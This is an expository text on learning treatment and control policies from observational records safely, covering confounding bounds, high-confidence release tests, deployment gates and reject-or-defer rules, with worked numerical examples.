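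The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the team judged them too risky for a trial with patients. Networks are hard to inspect, so even if the team corrected the asthma error, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, it wouldn't know what similar errors remained. The team instead chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each factor a visible weight. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could change asthma's weight.

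Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the 14,199 patients and found the asthma pattern again. In their model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared protective, which the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. Doctors can catch a pattern like this by inspecting the model when the pattern looks absurd to them, but they can easily miss a distortion that looks plausible.

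Treatment thresholds can create similar patterns in the data. If doctors treat everyone whose test result is above a round number, patients just above it may die less often than those just below, so the worse result looks safer. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) reports such jumps and reversals in mortality risk, which have persisted despite advances in medicine.

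### When a trial contradicts the records

A randomised trial guards against this problem because chance decides who receives the treatment. Earlier observational studies had suggested that hormone therapy protected older women against coronary heart disease, and doctors increasingly prescribed it for that purpose (Kallus and Zhou, 2018, *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*). The Women's Health Initiative, a large US research programme, then ran both an observational study and a randomised trial of the therapy. Its observational study also linked the therapy to less heart disease, with 40–50% fewer cases among users. But in the trial, heart disease was more common among women on hormones, and the researchers stopped that arm early because the treatment's overall risks exceeded its benefits. Prescriptions later fell by 80%.

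A common explanation is that women who chose hormone therapy also tended to exercise more and eat better, habits the records didn't include. A larger observational study would have made the false benefit look more certain.

A trial's result doesn't automatically apply to every patient, though. This trial enrolled few younger women, for whom the therapy may do more good than harm. So when a trial and observational records disagree, a hospital needs to compare its own patients with those in the trial.

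Often no trial exists to settle the matter. Nguyen and colleagues describe a large study of US Medicare patients that found fewer deaths among those whose sepsis care followed all the required steps. Critics reply that hospitals may miss steps mainly in complicated cases, which would make the steps look more effective than they are.

### Bounds on the effect

Confounded records still rule out some possibilities. In the example with hidden severity, 57 of the 90 patients who received the drug survived. Nobody knows how the other 110 would have done with the drug. If all of them had died, survival under the drug would have been 57 out of 200 (28.5%), and if all had lived, 167 out of 200 (83.5%). The same reasoning puts survival without the drug between 45.5% and 90.5%. The drug's effect therefore lies somewhere between −62 and +38 percentage points.

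The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, called partial identification, which gives a range when the data don't determine a single answer. For yes-or-no outcomes such as survival, the range for a drug's effect without further assumptions is always 100 percentage points wide and always includes zero, so it can never establish on its own that the drug helps.

Kallus and Zhou narrow the range by assuming a limit on how strongly hidden factors influenced treatment. They compare the odds that a patient receives a treatment, given only the recorded facts, with the odds given those facts and how the patient would fare on it. The two may differ by at most a factor of Γ (gamma). Setting Γ to 1 assumes there is no hidden confounding.

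The factor Γ turns each patient's weight into a range. In the example, 45% of patients received the drug, so ordinary weighting counts each of them as *W* = 1/0.45, or about 2.2 patients. With a limit of Γ, the weight can lie anywhere from 1 + (*W* − 1)/Γ to 1 + Γ(*W* − 1). For Γ = 1.5, this is 1.81 to 2.83. To find the lowest possible survival under the drug, we give the 57 survivors the low weight and the 33 who died the high one:

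(57 × 1.81) / (57 × 1.81 + 33 × 2.83) ≈ 52.5%

Swapping the weights gives the highest possible survival, about 73%. Repeating the calculation for untreated patients, and leaving chance aside, gives these ranges for the drug's effect:

| Assumption about hidden factors | Possible effect on survival |
|---|---|
| None (Γ = 1) | −19 points |
| Γ = 1.5 | −35 to −4 points |
| Γ = 3 | −59 to +21 points |
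| No limit | −62 to +38 points |

With Γ = 1.5, the drug appears harmful throughout the range, although it really adds five points. That limit is too low here because doctors withheld the drug from 55% of all patients but from only 32% of those who would die without it, so the odds differ by a factor of about 2.6. With Γ = 3, the range includes both benefit and harm. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) distinguishes the same two cases. A range entirely on one side of zero settles whether to treat, provided the limit is right, but if the range includes zero, neither choice is better in every possible case. The decision then depends on how one weighs the two possible mistakes.

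Kallus and Zhou's method calculates how much worse than the baseline each candidate policy could be under any hidden confounding that Γ allows. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case. The baseline can't be worse than itself, so the method keeps it if every alternative might do harm. Kallus and Zhou prove that the chosen policy will do no worse than the baseline, apart from a sampling error that shrinks as records accumulate. The proof holds only if Γ is large enough. If the hospital in the example already gave everyone the drug and set Γ at 1.5, following the method would lead it to withdraw the drug, and survival would fall from 75% to 70%.

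To test the method, Kallus and Zhou learned policies from 48,458 women in the hormone study and evaluated them on 13,594 women in the trial. They measured blood pressure and added an artificial bonus for each treated woman to represent relief from menopause symptoms. With a moderate bonus, standard methods did worse than treating nobody, while the robust method did better for some values of Γ. With a large bonus, treatment benefited almost everyone, and the robust method did worse than a standard one because it treated too few women.

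To choose Γ, an analyst can leave out one recorded factor at a time and see how much the odds of treatment change. In the hormone study, leaving one out changed the odds by no more than about 20%, except for factors as influential as age. But the records can't rule out a hidden factor stronger than the recorded ones.

### Would one more variable settle it?

Recording a missing variable can remove a conflict between two hospitals' data, because the conflict may come from a real difference that the doctors reacted to but did not record. In the example with hidden severity, the conflict disappears once doctors record severity. The table then shows that the drug helps severe cases and makes no difference in mild ones.

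Comparing patients of the same severity works because severity explains why doctors chose the drug, and because each severity group contains both treated and untreated patients. If doctors had treated every severe case and no mild ones, recording severity would explain why survival differed but would not show the drug's effect. Even in the table, the comparison for severe cases includes only 20 untreated patients, so sampling error is a problem again.

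*Better Measurement or Larger Samples* (2026) compares recording more about each person with collecting data on more people. It shows that when a policy uses only recorded characteristics, its worst-case shortfall from the best possible policy has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* as the number of people *n* grows. The other depends on how much the treatment's effect varies for reasons that the recorded characteristics don't explain, and it remains however large *n* becomes. In the two-hospital example, a policy that ignores the hospital falls four points per patient short of the best policy, with 500 records or five million. If the treatment had added two points at B instead of removing 20, ignoring the hospital would make no difference, because treating everyone would be right at both. So an extra variable is worth recording only if it could change the decision for somebody.

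Knowing which hospital a patient attends solves the problem for A and B but not for a third hospital, C. Before C adopts the treatment, someone has to find out why it fails at B. Patients there may be older, for example, or already take another drug.

Sometimes no one can tell from the data that a variable is missing. The 200 records would look the same if all the patients were equally ill and the drug really lowered survival by 19 points. No analysis of those records can distinguish that situation from the one in the table, where the drug helps. To tell them apart, the hospital needs outside evidence, such as a randomised trial or a new sample in which doctors record severity before choosing a treatment.

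### Outcomes that pull in different directions

Outcomes can still conflict when the facts are certain. Suppose that without an operation, 70 of every 100 patients with a brain injury survive, 10 of them with severe disability. With the operation, 80 survive, 25 of them with severe disability. The operation saves ten lives, but five fewer patients survive without severe disability.

Let *w* be the value of survival with severe disability, on a scale where death is 0 and survival without severe disability is 1. Operating scores 55 + 25*w* and not operating scores 60 + 10*w*, so operating is better if *w* is above one third. Data from more patients would make the four counts more precise but couldn't determine *w*.

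Policies learned from real records also depend on such choices. Liu and colleagues first rewarded their sepsis policy only for whether the patient survived, and it recommended an average of 485 mL of fluid every four hours. When they used the same records but added a reward for short-term improvement in the patient's predicted risk of death, the average fell to 419 mL.

A procedure can at least check whether the choice of weights affects which policy ranks highest. If one policy ranks highest for every value of *w* that people find reasonable, they don't need to agree on a single value. Otherwise, the procedure can leave the decision to patients and their doctors.

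## How can a learning procedure return no policy at all?

A learning procedure can return no policy if its designer adds a test that a candidate policy must pass before release. If the candidate fails, the hospital keeps its existing practice. In 2015, Philip Thomas and colleagues published an early method of this kind, called high-confidence policy improvement. The user sets a minimum value, such as the baseline policy's value, and the algorithm releases a new policy only if the data show with high confidence that it meets this minimum.

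Thomas and colleagues extended the idea in 2017 so that users could also rule out other kinds of harm, such as more frequent low blood sugar. A later version of this work appeared in the journal *Science* in 2019. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

Pr(*g*(*a*(*D*)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here *D* is the data, *a* is the algorithm, and *a*(*D*) is the policy it returns for those data. The user chooses *g*, which measures a particular harm and is above zero when a policy causes it. A hospital could define *g* as the recovery rate under existing practice minus the rate under the new policy. The user also chooses δ, the highest acceptable probability of returning a harmful policy. Returning No Solution Found counts as harmless.

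The probability describes the algorithm. Any given policy is either harmful or harmless, whatever the records contain, but the algorithm returns different policies for different records. If δ is 5% and we could collect new records many times and run the algorithm on each set, at most one run in 20 would return a harmful policy.

Users don't need to know which policies cause harm, as long as they can recognise harm when it occurs. Designers often subtract a penalty for harm from the objective instead. Thomas and colleagues point out that the right weight for the penalty depends on facts about the problem that users rarely know. With few records, even a heavy penalty may fail, because a harmful policy can look harmless in a small sample.

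### Half the records to choose, half to test

Thomas and colleagues' basic design has four steps:

1. Split the records at random into two sets.
2. Use the first set to choose one candidate policy.
3. Use the second set to calculate an upper confidence bound on the harm *g* of this candidate.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is no higher than zero. Otherwise, return No Solution Found.

If harm means a lower value than the baseline, the third step is to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's improvement, and the candidate passes if this bound is at least zero.

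In the second step, the algorithm looks for the best policy among those it predicts will pass the test. A policy that relies on a rarely used drug may have the highest estimated value, but the estimate is so imprecise that the policy would probably fail. The algorithm therefore does better to propose a policy with a lower estimated value that is more likely to pass.

The split protects against the optimiser's curse. Suppose 20 candidates are all slightly harmful and each has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If a hospital tests each on separate patients and releases any that passes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With the split, only one candidate reaches the test, so the chance is 5%.

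If the user has only a few candidate policies, the algorithm can skip the split and test each one on all the records. With *l* candidates, each test must be stricter, with an error probability of at most δ/*l*, so that the probability of releasing a harmful policy is still at most δ.

### How many patients the test needs

Suppose that a patient's improvement under the new policy can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, that the average in the test set is 0.08, and that δ is 5%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives the lower bound

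lower bound = average − range × √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*)

where *n* is the number of patients in the test set and the range is 2. With 200 patients, the bound is 0.08 − 0.17, or about −0.09. The new policy might therefore be worse than existing practice, and the algorithm returns No Solution Found. If the average stays at 0.08, the policy passes with about 940 patients. As the hospital also needs patients for choosing the candidate, an even split requires about 1,870 records. Testing 20 candidates at the stricter level on all the records would require the same number, and with more than 20 candidates splitting is cheaper.

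These figures are optimistic because the hospital has to weight its records, which widens the range. In the two-drug hospital, a younger patient who recovered on B counts as five recoveries under the new policy and one under existing practice, a difference of +4. A younger patient who recovered on A counts as zero under the new policy and one under existing practice, a difference of −1. The range from −1 to +4 is 5, while the estimated improvement is only 4.5 percentage points. With 200 patients, the lower bound is −39 points, and passing would take about 18,500 patients in the test set. If doctors had given B to only one younger patient in 20, passing with the same improvement would take nearly 300,000 patients.

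Hoeffding's inequality is very cautious because it holds for every possible distribution of outcomes within the range. Student's *t*-test requires less data because it also uses how much the outcomes vary, but it assumes the average is approximately normally distributed. If the improvements in the first example have a standard deviation of 0.5, the *t*-test gives a lower bound of about +0.02 with 200 patients, and the policy passes. So the same records can lead to release or refusal, depending on the bound.

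Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use such approximate bounds quasi-Seldonian. They compared both kinds on their artificial job applicants, allowing a gap of at most 0.1 between the two groups' average errors. The version with Hoeffding's inequality needed about 500,000 applicants before it returned a solution more than half the time, while the *t*-test version needed about 1,500. In 2,000 trials, the *t*-test version still exceeded the limit less than 5% of the time.

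The approximation can fail when harm is rare and severe. Suppose a policy improves 99% of patients by 0.005 and makes the other 1% worse by a full point, so it does harm on average. The chance that 200 test patients include nobody from that 1% is 13%. All 200 then show the same small gain, and because the gains don't vary, the policy passes the *t*-test. The harmful policy is therefore released with probability 13% instead of 5%. With Hoeffding's inequality, the policy would be refused here.

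Both bounds also require that the estimate is right on average. In the earlier example with hidden severity, withdrawing the drug from everyone would lower survival from 74% to 70%, but the estimate from the records is that it would raise survival to 83%. With enough patients, that policy would pass either test.

### Insulin doses for a simulated patient

The diabetes experiment shows what a release test can do under favourable conditions. Thomas and colleagues calculated the insulin dose before a meal as

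dose = (blood glucose − target) / *CF* + carbohydrates in the meal / *CR*

A diabetologist normally guesses *CF* and *CR* for each patient and adjusts them every three to six months. In the experiment, the doctor instead gave ranges of 10 to 15 for *CF* and 8.5 to 11 for *CR*, and used a random pair from these ranges each day. For this patient, a *CR* of about 10 was close to the best setting, while 8.5 often caused dangerously low blood sugar. A learning algorithm could replace the doctor's ranges with one of 27 narrower options, each covering a quarter of the original area.

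The standard algorithm chose the option with the highest estimated reward. The reward penalised low blood sugar twice as heavily as high blood sugar at the same distance from the ideal level. Results on single days varied so much that a harmful option could easily have the highest estimate, and the algorithm often chose one.

The quasi-Seldonian algorithm used the same reward, but first discarded every option it couldn't show to be at least as safe as the doctor's ranges with respect to low blood sugar. It used *t*-tests with a δ of 5%, shared among all the comparisons. It sometimes changed the treatment after only one month of data. It made no harmful changes in 200 trials, which would be unlikely if the true rate were above about 1.5%, so it seems to have stayed well within the 5% limit.

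These results came from a single simulated adult, although the US Food and Drug Administration accepts the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical tests. The data also had advantages that hospital records rarely offer. Because the settings were random, there was no confounding, and about a quarter of the days fell within each option. Six months of data therefore provided about 45 relevant days for every comparison. Each day had only one pair of settings, which avoided the long products of weights that make sequences of decisions hard to evaluate.

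### Keeping the old action where records are thin

When a hospital tests a new policy as a whole, changes to a few rare treatments may make the estimate too imprecise for the policy to pass. The hospital then also loses the improvements to common treatments. Baseline bootstrapping avoids this by changing the policy only where the records contain enough examples.

Scholl and colleagues describe two versions of the method. Like Decision Points RL, both rely on a minimum count for each action in each situation. Suppose the records for one situation show that doctors gave drug A to 140 patients (70%), B to 40 (20%) and C to 20 (10%). With a threshold of 30, C is too rare to judge. The first version must keep giving C to 10% of patients, but it can divide the other 90% between A and B in any proportion. If B has the better estimate, the new policy gives B to 90% and C to 10%. The second version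 may also reduce the use of C, but not increase it, so it gives B to everyone. The second version has no proof of safety, but it performed better in its inventors' tests.

If no action reaches the threshold, the algorithm returns the baseline, which has the same effect as a refusal. With more data, it departs from the baseline in more situations, whereas high-confidence policy improvement keeps the baseline everywhere until a whole policy passes its test. Scholl and colleagues left high-confidence policy improvement out of their comparison because earlier studies had found that it did worse than many other algorithms.

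The drawback is that nobody tests the finished policy, so its safety depends on the threshold. Scholl and colleagues examined this on a small simulated problem with 25 positions and five actions, in which a boat should stay close to a waterfall without going over it. The boat scores about 30 points under the baseline. To guarantee with 95% confidence that a new policy loses no more than eight points, the first version would need a threshold of about two million records for a single action in a single position. The threshold that gave the best results in their tests was seven. With that threshold, the algorithm does well in simulation, but its proven guarantee is practically meaningless.

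Another algorithm in the comparison estimates how uncertain each action's value is and avoids actions when the uncertainty is too high. Its guarantee is only approximate, but it became useful with less data. With up to 50,000 recorded steps, it essentially returned the baseline. With 500,000, it averaged 37.7 points in the worst 1% of runs, against 29.5 for the baseline used in that test.

Bootstrapping and a release test don't exclude each other, since a hospital can also test a policy that leaves some cases to the baseline.

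### Gates before deployment

Steier recommends two checks, or gates, in sequence. The first measures data support, and a policy passes if it meets three conditions at every step of the treatment:

- The effective sample size is at least 200.
- No more than 1% of the importance weights are above 30.
- No more than 5% of the leverage scores are above 0.5. A leverage score lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much a fitted value depends on a single record.

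The example with 17,000 patients and ten treatment steps would fail because its effective sample size is only 17. The two-drug hospital would fail too. It has 110 patients whose treatment matches the new policy, but their unequal weights reduce the effective sample size to about 65.

At the second gate, the user calculates a certificate, an upper bound on how far the policy's value falls short of the best possible value. The user deploys the policy only if this bound is within a chosen tolerance. The user keeps recalculating the bound during use and stops using the policy if it rises above the tolerance.

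Steier illustrates the procedure with a robot on a grid of 100 squares. The records contain 5,000 runs with random moves, but the trained policy mostly uses routes that random moves seldom follow. The effective sample size is therefore only 74, and the policy fails all three conditions. Adding 200 runs that follow the trained policy with some random variation raises the effective sample size to 312, and the policy passes with a certificate of 0.12, below the tolerance of 0.15. A few relevant records can thus be more useful than thousands of irrelevant ones. But collecting them meant trying out a policy that had just failed, which a hospital may not be able to do.

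The thresholds are rules of thumb. Nobody has yet shown how often such a data gate passes policies it should stop, and Steier lists this as an open problem. The certificate also compares the policy with the best possible one, but the hospital needs to know whether the policy beats existing practice. If the doctors are already within 0.05 of the best possible result, a policy that falls short by 0.12 would pass and still make patients worse off. Steier advises comparing an interval estimate of the policy's value with that of existing practice, which addresses this problem if the user makes the comparison a condition for deployment.

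### A three-way rule for factories

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to industrial control. Its method determines whether a plant should use a trained controller. If not, a conventional controller runs the plant.

The user first specifies the conditions the controller must handle, such as sensor noise and delays. In the experiments, 70% of scenarios were normal and 30% were stressful. A controller fails a scenario if it scores below 0.8 on a measure that combines safety violations, worst-case results and recovery time. It counts as unsafe if it fails more than 5% of scenarios.

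The method runs each new controller in a simulator, concentrating on conditions where it is close to failing, and a neural network uses the results to predict how risky the controller is. To find out how far these predictions can be trusted, Jang and colleagues compare them with the known results of 500 other controllers. This yields a safety margin *q*, which they add to every prediction. The decision then follows three rules:

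- Deploy if the predicted risk plus *q* is at most 5%.
- Don't deploy if the predicted risk alone is above 5%.
- Abstain in all other cases.

These outcomes match deploying, rejecting and refusing in the hospital example, except that rejection here requires only a high prediction, not statistical proof that the controller is unsafe.

Jang and colleagues tested the method on simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant and compared it with 14 alternatives. Of the controllers it deployed, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. The decision rate, which counts both deployments and rejections, was 88.6%. Removing the option to abstain raised the share of unsafe deployments to 16.4%, a larger increase than from removing any other part they tested. The share also rose, to 19.4%, when actual conditions differed from the specified ones by 30%.

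All these results come from simulators, and the paper mill simulator is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check that half of the evidence. The fallback isn't perfectly safe. It is a stricter version of a conventional controller that had a failure rate of 11.2% in the same comparison.

### "Deployed and unsafe" is a weaker promise than it sounds

Jang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the probability that a controller is both deployed and unsafe is at most 10%. They call this event a "false-go", but they also use the term for the share of deployed controllers that are unsafe, which they measured at 4.4%. The proof doesn't limit that share. If the method judges 100 controllers, the bound allows ten of them, on average, to be both deployed and unsafe, however few it deploys.

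| Deployed, out of 100 | Unsafe deployments permitted | Permitted share of deployments that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 12.5% |
| 40 | 10 | 25% |
| 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 100% |

The last column matters to a plant manager about to switch on a deployed controller. The more often the method abstains or rejects, the weaker the bound is for the controllers that remain.

The method can sometimes satisfy its guarantee without ever abstaining. The margin *q* comes from a score for each of the 500 known controllers. The score is zero for a safe controller and one minus the predicted risk for an unsafe one. To meet the 10% limit, the method sets *q* to the 451st smallest score. If fewer than 50 of the 500 are unsafe, that score is zero, so the method adds no margin and never abstains. The guarantee still holds, but only because fewer than about 10% of the controllers were unsafe to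 begin with, so it would hold even if the plant deployed all of them.

The Seldonian constraint has the same weakness, because every refusal satisfies it. Hospitals might test 1,000 candidate policies, of which 900 are slightly harmful and 100 are good. If 5% of the harmful ones and half of the good ones pass, the hospitals release 45 harmful policies and 50 good ones. Only 4.5% of the tests led to a harmful release, which satisfies the constraint, but almost half of the released policies do harm. To limit that share, hospitals need better candidates, a stricter δ, or enough data for most good policies to pass.

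### After a refusal

An algorithm that always refuses is safe but useless, so Thomas and colleagues want the designer's objective to give it a low score. A hospital can also work out in advance how often a good policy would pass, just as clinical trial organisers calculate how many patients they need. When tested with Hoeffding's inequality on 200 patients, the policy with a true average improvement of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would pass less than 1% of the time, so the hospital would learn almost nothing from a refusal. It would pass half the time with 940 patients and 90% of the time with about 1,500.

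A hospital that gets a refusal will be tempted to try another candidate. If each harmful candidate has a 5% chance of being released, ten independent attempts with harmful candidates have about a 40% chance of releasing at least one. Retesting the same policy whenever more patients arrive causes a similar problem, because each test gives a harmful policy another chance to pass by luck.

The hospital can prevent this by dividing δ among all the attempts it might make. For example, it can allow an error probability of 2.5% for the first attempt, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous probability for each later one. The total then never exceeds 5%, but later attempts need more data. To pass on the tenth attempt, a policy with an average improvement of 0.08 would need about 3,100 test patients instead of 940.

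This budget works even if the hospital reuses the same test patients, as long as the analysts learn only that a candidate failed. If they also see how the test patients fared, they can adapt the next candidate to them, and the second half of the records no longer provides an independent test. DEPLOY-RL has a similar limitation. Its proof assumes that a new controller comes from the same source as the 500 known ones, and Jang and colleagues say that choosing controllers selectively violates this assumption. An engineer who keeps training controllers until one passes is choosing selectively.

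### Harms that nobody wrote down

A release test checks only for the harms in *g*. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework doesn't prevent harms that the user never considered. Even a known harm can go unchecked if *g* leaves it out. In the diabetes experiment, *g* measured only low blood sugar, so a policy that gave too little insulin would have satisfied the constraint easily, although high blood sugar is also dangerous over time. The reward did penalise high blood sugar, but this only lowered such a policy's score and didn't guarantee that the algorithm would avoid it.

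Users can add more constraints, each with its own δ. With two constraints at a δ of 5% each, the chance that the algorithm violates at least one can be as high as 10%. Each additional constraint is also another test that a good policy may fail for lack of data.

The definition of *g* also determines who is protected. In the earlier example of two hospitals, treating everyone raised the pooled success rate by four points but lowered hospital B's rate by 20 points. If *g* measures only the pooled result, this policy passes once there are enough records. To protect particular groups, the user has to write a constraint for each one. Suppose there are ten groups, with an average improvement of 0.08 in each and a total δ of 5%. Hoeffding's inequality then requires about 1,660 test patients per group, or 16,600 in all, compared with 940 for a single constraint on the average.

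## How can a policy decline individual cases?

A deployed policy should decline a case when every decision it could make would do more harm, on average, than passing the case to a human. This comparison is easy if the policy's probabilities are accurate and every referral does the same amount of harm. But the human may handle the case worse than the policy would, and nobody learns how a treated patient would have done without the treatment. Newer methods address these two problems.

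### Chow's rule

Suppose a program assigns each X-ray to one of several diagnoses. A wrong diagnosis costs 1, a right one costs nothing, and passing the image to a radiologist costs *c*. If the most probable diagnosis has probability *q*, choosing it costs 1 − *q* on average, and choosing any other costs at least as much. The program should therefore abstain when 1 − *q* exceeds *c*, in other words when

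*q* < 1 − *c*

C. K. Chow described this rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If *c* is 0.2, the program abstains whenever its best diagnosis has a probability below 80%. With only two possible diagnoses, one always has a probability of at least 50%, so the program never abstains if *c* is 0.5 or more.

Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how often the program abstains at each threshold. Suppose the program decides 100 more images when the threshold is lowered from 81% to 80%. The most likely diagnosis for each of these images has a probability between 80% and 81%, so on average between 19 and 20 of them will be wrong. Adding up the expected errors from each such step gives the expected total without anyone checking a diagnosis.

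Both results require correct probabilities. When the estimates contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions, according to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000). That paper proposes a separate threshold for each class, so a designer could set a stricter one for a disease whose probability the program overestimates. Probabilities are especially hard to estimate with deep neural networks, according to *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). However, the program doesn't need exact values, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. If *c* is 0.2, the program accepts a diagnosis whether its probability is 88% or 96%, because both are above 80%.

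If the probabilities are correct and every referral carries the same loss, this rule gives the lowest possible average loss across the population the probabilities apply to. But it doesn't limit the number of errors in any particular group of patients.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

Suppose a treatment has serious side effects, so we assign a loss of 20 to treating a patient who wouldn't benefit. We assign a loss of 5 to withholding it from a patient who would benefit, and a loss of 1 to referring a patient to a specialist. If *q* is now the probability that the patient would benefit, the expected loss is 20(1 − *q*) for treating and 5*q* for withholding.

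| Probability of benefit | Cost of treating | Cost of withholding | Cost of referral | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.6 | 4.85 | 1 | Treat |
| 0.90 | 2 | 4.5 | 1 | Refer |
| 0.50 | 10 | 2.5 | 1 | Refer |
| 0.10 | 18 | 0.5 | 1 | Withhold |

Treating has a lower expected loss than referring if 20(1 − *q*) is below 1, so the policy should treat when *q* is above 0.95. Withholding treatment has a lower expected loss than referring if 5*q* is below 1, so the policy should withhold when *q* is below 0.20. Between these values, it should refer the patient. If the loss from a referral were 2 instead of 1, the policy would treat above 0.90 and withhold below 0.40.

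Without the option to refer, the policy would switch from withholding to treating at a probability of 0.80, where either choice has an expected loss of 4. Referral is therefore never the best choice if its loss is greater than 4, even if that loss is smaller than the loss from either mistake. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) gives the general form of this rule for unequal losses.

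### Comparing the policy with the human

A fixed penalty for referral implies that whoever receives the cases handles all of them equally well. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) drop this assumption and call the more general problem learning to defer. In their example, a program often misses melanomas that lack pigment, so Chow's rule would send possible cases to a doctor. If the doctor misses even more of these melanomas, the program should decide despite its uncertainty.

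Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that the overall error rate is lowest if the program defers whenever

*q* ≤ probability that the human is right about a case like this

where *q* is again the probability of the program's best answer. Suppose the program is 70% sure in one case, and doctors get 60% of such cases right. In another it is 90% sure, and doctors get 97% right. With *c* at 0.2, Chow's rule refers the first case and decides the second, which is the wrong choice both times. If the human's time also has a cost, the designer can subtract it from the right-hand side.

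Mozannar and Sontag train a single neural network with an extra output, "defer", for handing the case to a human. In each training case, the training objective rewards a high score on the right class and, if the human was right, also a high score on "defer". They prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, this produces the optimal rule. Another approach is to train one model for the task and a second to predict when the human is right, then compare their probabilities. Mozannar and Sontag object that the task model may then waste limited capacity on cases that the human would handle anyway.

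They tested the method on small photographs of ten kinds of objects and animals. In one experiment, a simulated human recognised five of the ten kinds perfectly and guessed at the rest. With 2,000 training images, joint training led to 70.1% correct decisions, compared with 62.3% for two separate models. In another experiment, the simulated human gave answers taken from real people's labels and was right 95.2% of the time on its own. Joint training raised accuracy to 96.3%, while the separate models reached 95.1%, no better than the human alone. But the jointly trained program decided 52% of the images itself, compared with 79% for the separate models.

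Madras and colleagues trained a program to predict from US criminal records which defendants would reoffend, and to defer some cases to a simulated decision-maker. The decision-maker was unreliable for younger defendants and less accurate overall than the program. The program learned to defer fewer of the younger defendants' cases, and the best combination of the two was more accurate than either alone. However, the simulated decision-maker, unlike a real judge, had access to whether each defendant had gone on to commit a violent offence, which gave away the answer for those who had.

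Combining a program with a fair human can also make decisions less fair than either alone. In Mozannar and Sontag's test, a simulated human wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English as offensive about 3 percentage points more often than other tweets. The gap was 23 points for the program, and 45 points when separately trained models decided whether the human or the program handled each tweet. A designer who wants fair results therefore has to test the combined system.

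Learning to defer aims to minimize the average error of the human and program together on cases like those in the training data, but that error may still be unacceptably high. If both do badly on some kind of case, the method only picks whichever does less badly. It also assumes that the human will be as accurate on deferred cases as on similar cases in the records.

Recent work extends the method to several experts:

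- *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) proves error bounds for the family of models that a designer actually uses, so the theory no longer requires unlimited flexibility.
- *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with experts who change during use.
- *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) also chooses what extra information to give the expert, since a test result may help one specialist more than another.

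According to the paper on advice, networks with extra "defer" outputs can also fit the data poorly despite the proofs. One likely reason is that these outputs compete with the classes. If the right class is certain and the human is right 95% of the time, Mozannar and Sontag's ideal network gives that class a score of only 51% and "defer" 49%. Each additional expert would add another competing output. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) avoids this by estimating the class probabilities and each expert's usefulness separately.

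### Only one outcome per person

Learning to defer requires training records that contain the right answer. Records of diagnoses often do, because a biopsy can show whether a mole was cancerous, but records of treatment choices don't, because each one shows only the outcome of the treatment the patient received.

Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, begin with the example of a treatment that helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. If each outcome is either good or bad, a randomised trial would find good outcomes in 60% of treated and 40% of untreated patients, but a treatment that harms nobody can produce the same figures.

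| Share of patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment helps | 60% | 20% |
| Treatment harms | 40% | 0% |
| Good outcome either way | 0% | 40% |
| Bad outcome either way | 0% | 40% |
| **Good outcomes with treatment** | 60% | 60% |
| **Good outcomes without treatment** | 40% | 40% |

In the earlier cost table, the probability of benefit is 60% for one treatment and 20% for the other, but both improve the average outcome by 20 points. Enlarging the trial would not help to distinguish them, because no one can calculate the probability of benefit from the trial alone. A policy that maximises the average outcome would give either treatment to everyone, which may be unacceptable if the treatment harms 40% of the people who receive it.

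In their method for declining treatment decisions, Sawarni and colleagues accept this limit and work with average outcomes. Jin and Egami instead assume the greatest harm consistent with the data.

### Abstaining where good policies disagree

Sawarni and colleagues use disagreement between good policies as a sign that the evidence is weak. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Split the records in half, and use one half to find the policy with the highest estimated value.
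2. Collect all policies whose estimates are so close to the highest that chance could explain the gap.
3. For each of these, create a version that abstains wherever it disagrees with the top policy.
4. Use the other half of the records to choose the version with the highest estimated value.

In the two-drug hospital, the top policy gives B to younger patients and A to older ones. Giving A to everyone scores five points lower, a gap that could be due to chance. The two policies differ only on younger patients, so the algorithm considers a policy that gives A to older patients and abstains on younger ones.

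To compare versions, the algorithm scores each abstention as the result of a coin toss between the two treatments plus a bonus *p*. Among older patients, A is five points better than the coin toss, so abstaining scores higher only if *p* is more than five points. In general, the better treatment beats a coin toss by half the difference between the treatments, so abstaining scores higher where that difference is less than 2*p*.

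Sawarni and colleagues compare the resulting policy, including its bonuses, with the best candidate policy that never abstains. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it falls short by no more than a constant times

[*d* log(*n*/*d*) + log(1/δ)] / (*p* *n* κ²)

Here *n* is the number of records, *d* measures the complexity of the candidate policies, and κ is a lower limit on any patient's probability of receiving each treatment.

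Apart from the logarithm, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. Without abstention, it generally shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*n*, so reducing it tenfold takes about 100 times as many records instead of about ten times. The difference comes from patients for whom both treatments work almost equally well. Finding out which is better for them takes many records, and the bonus makes this unnecessary.

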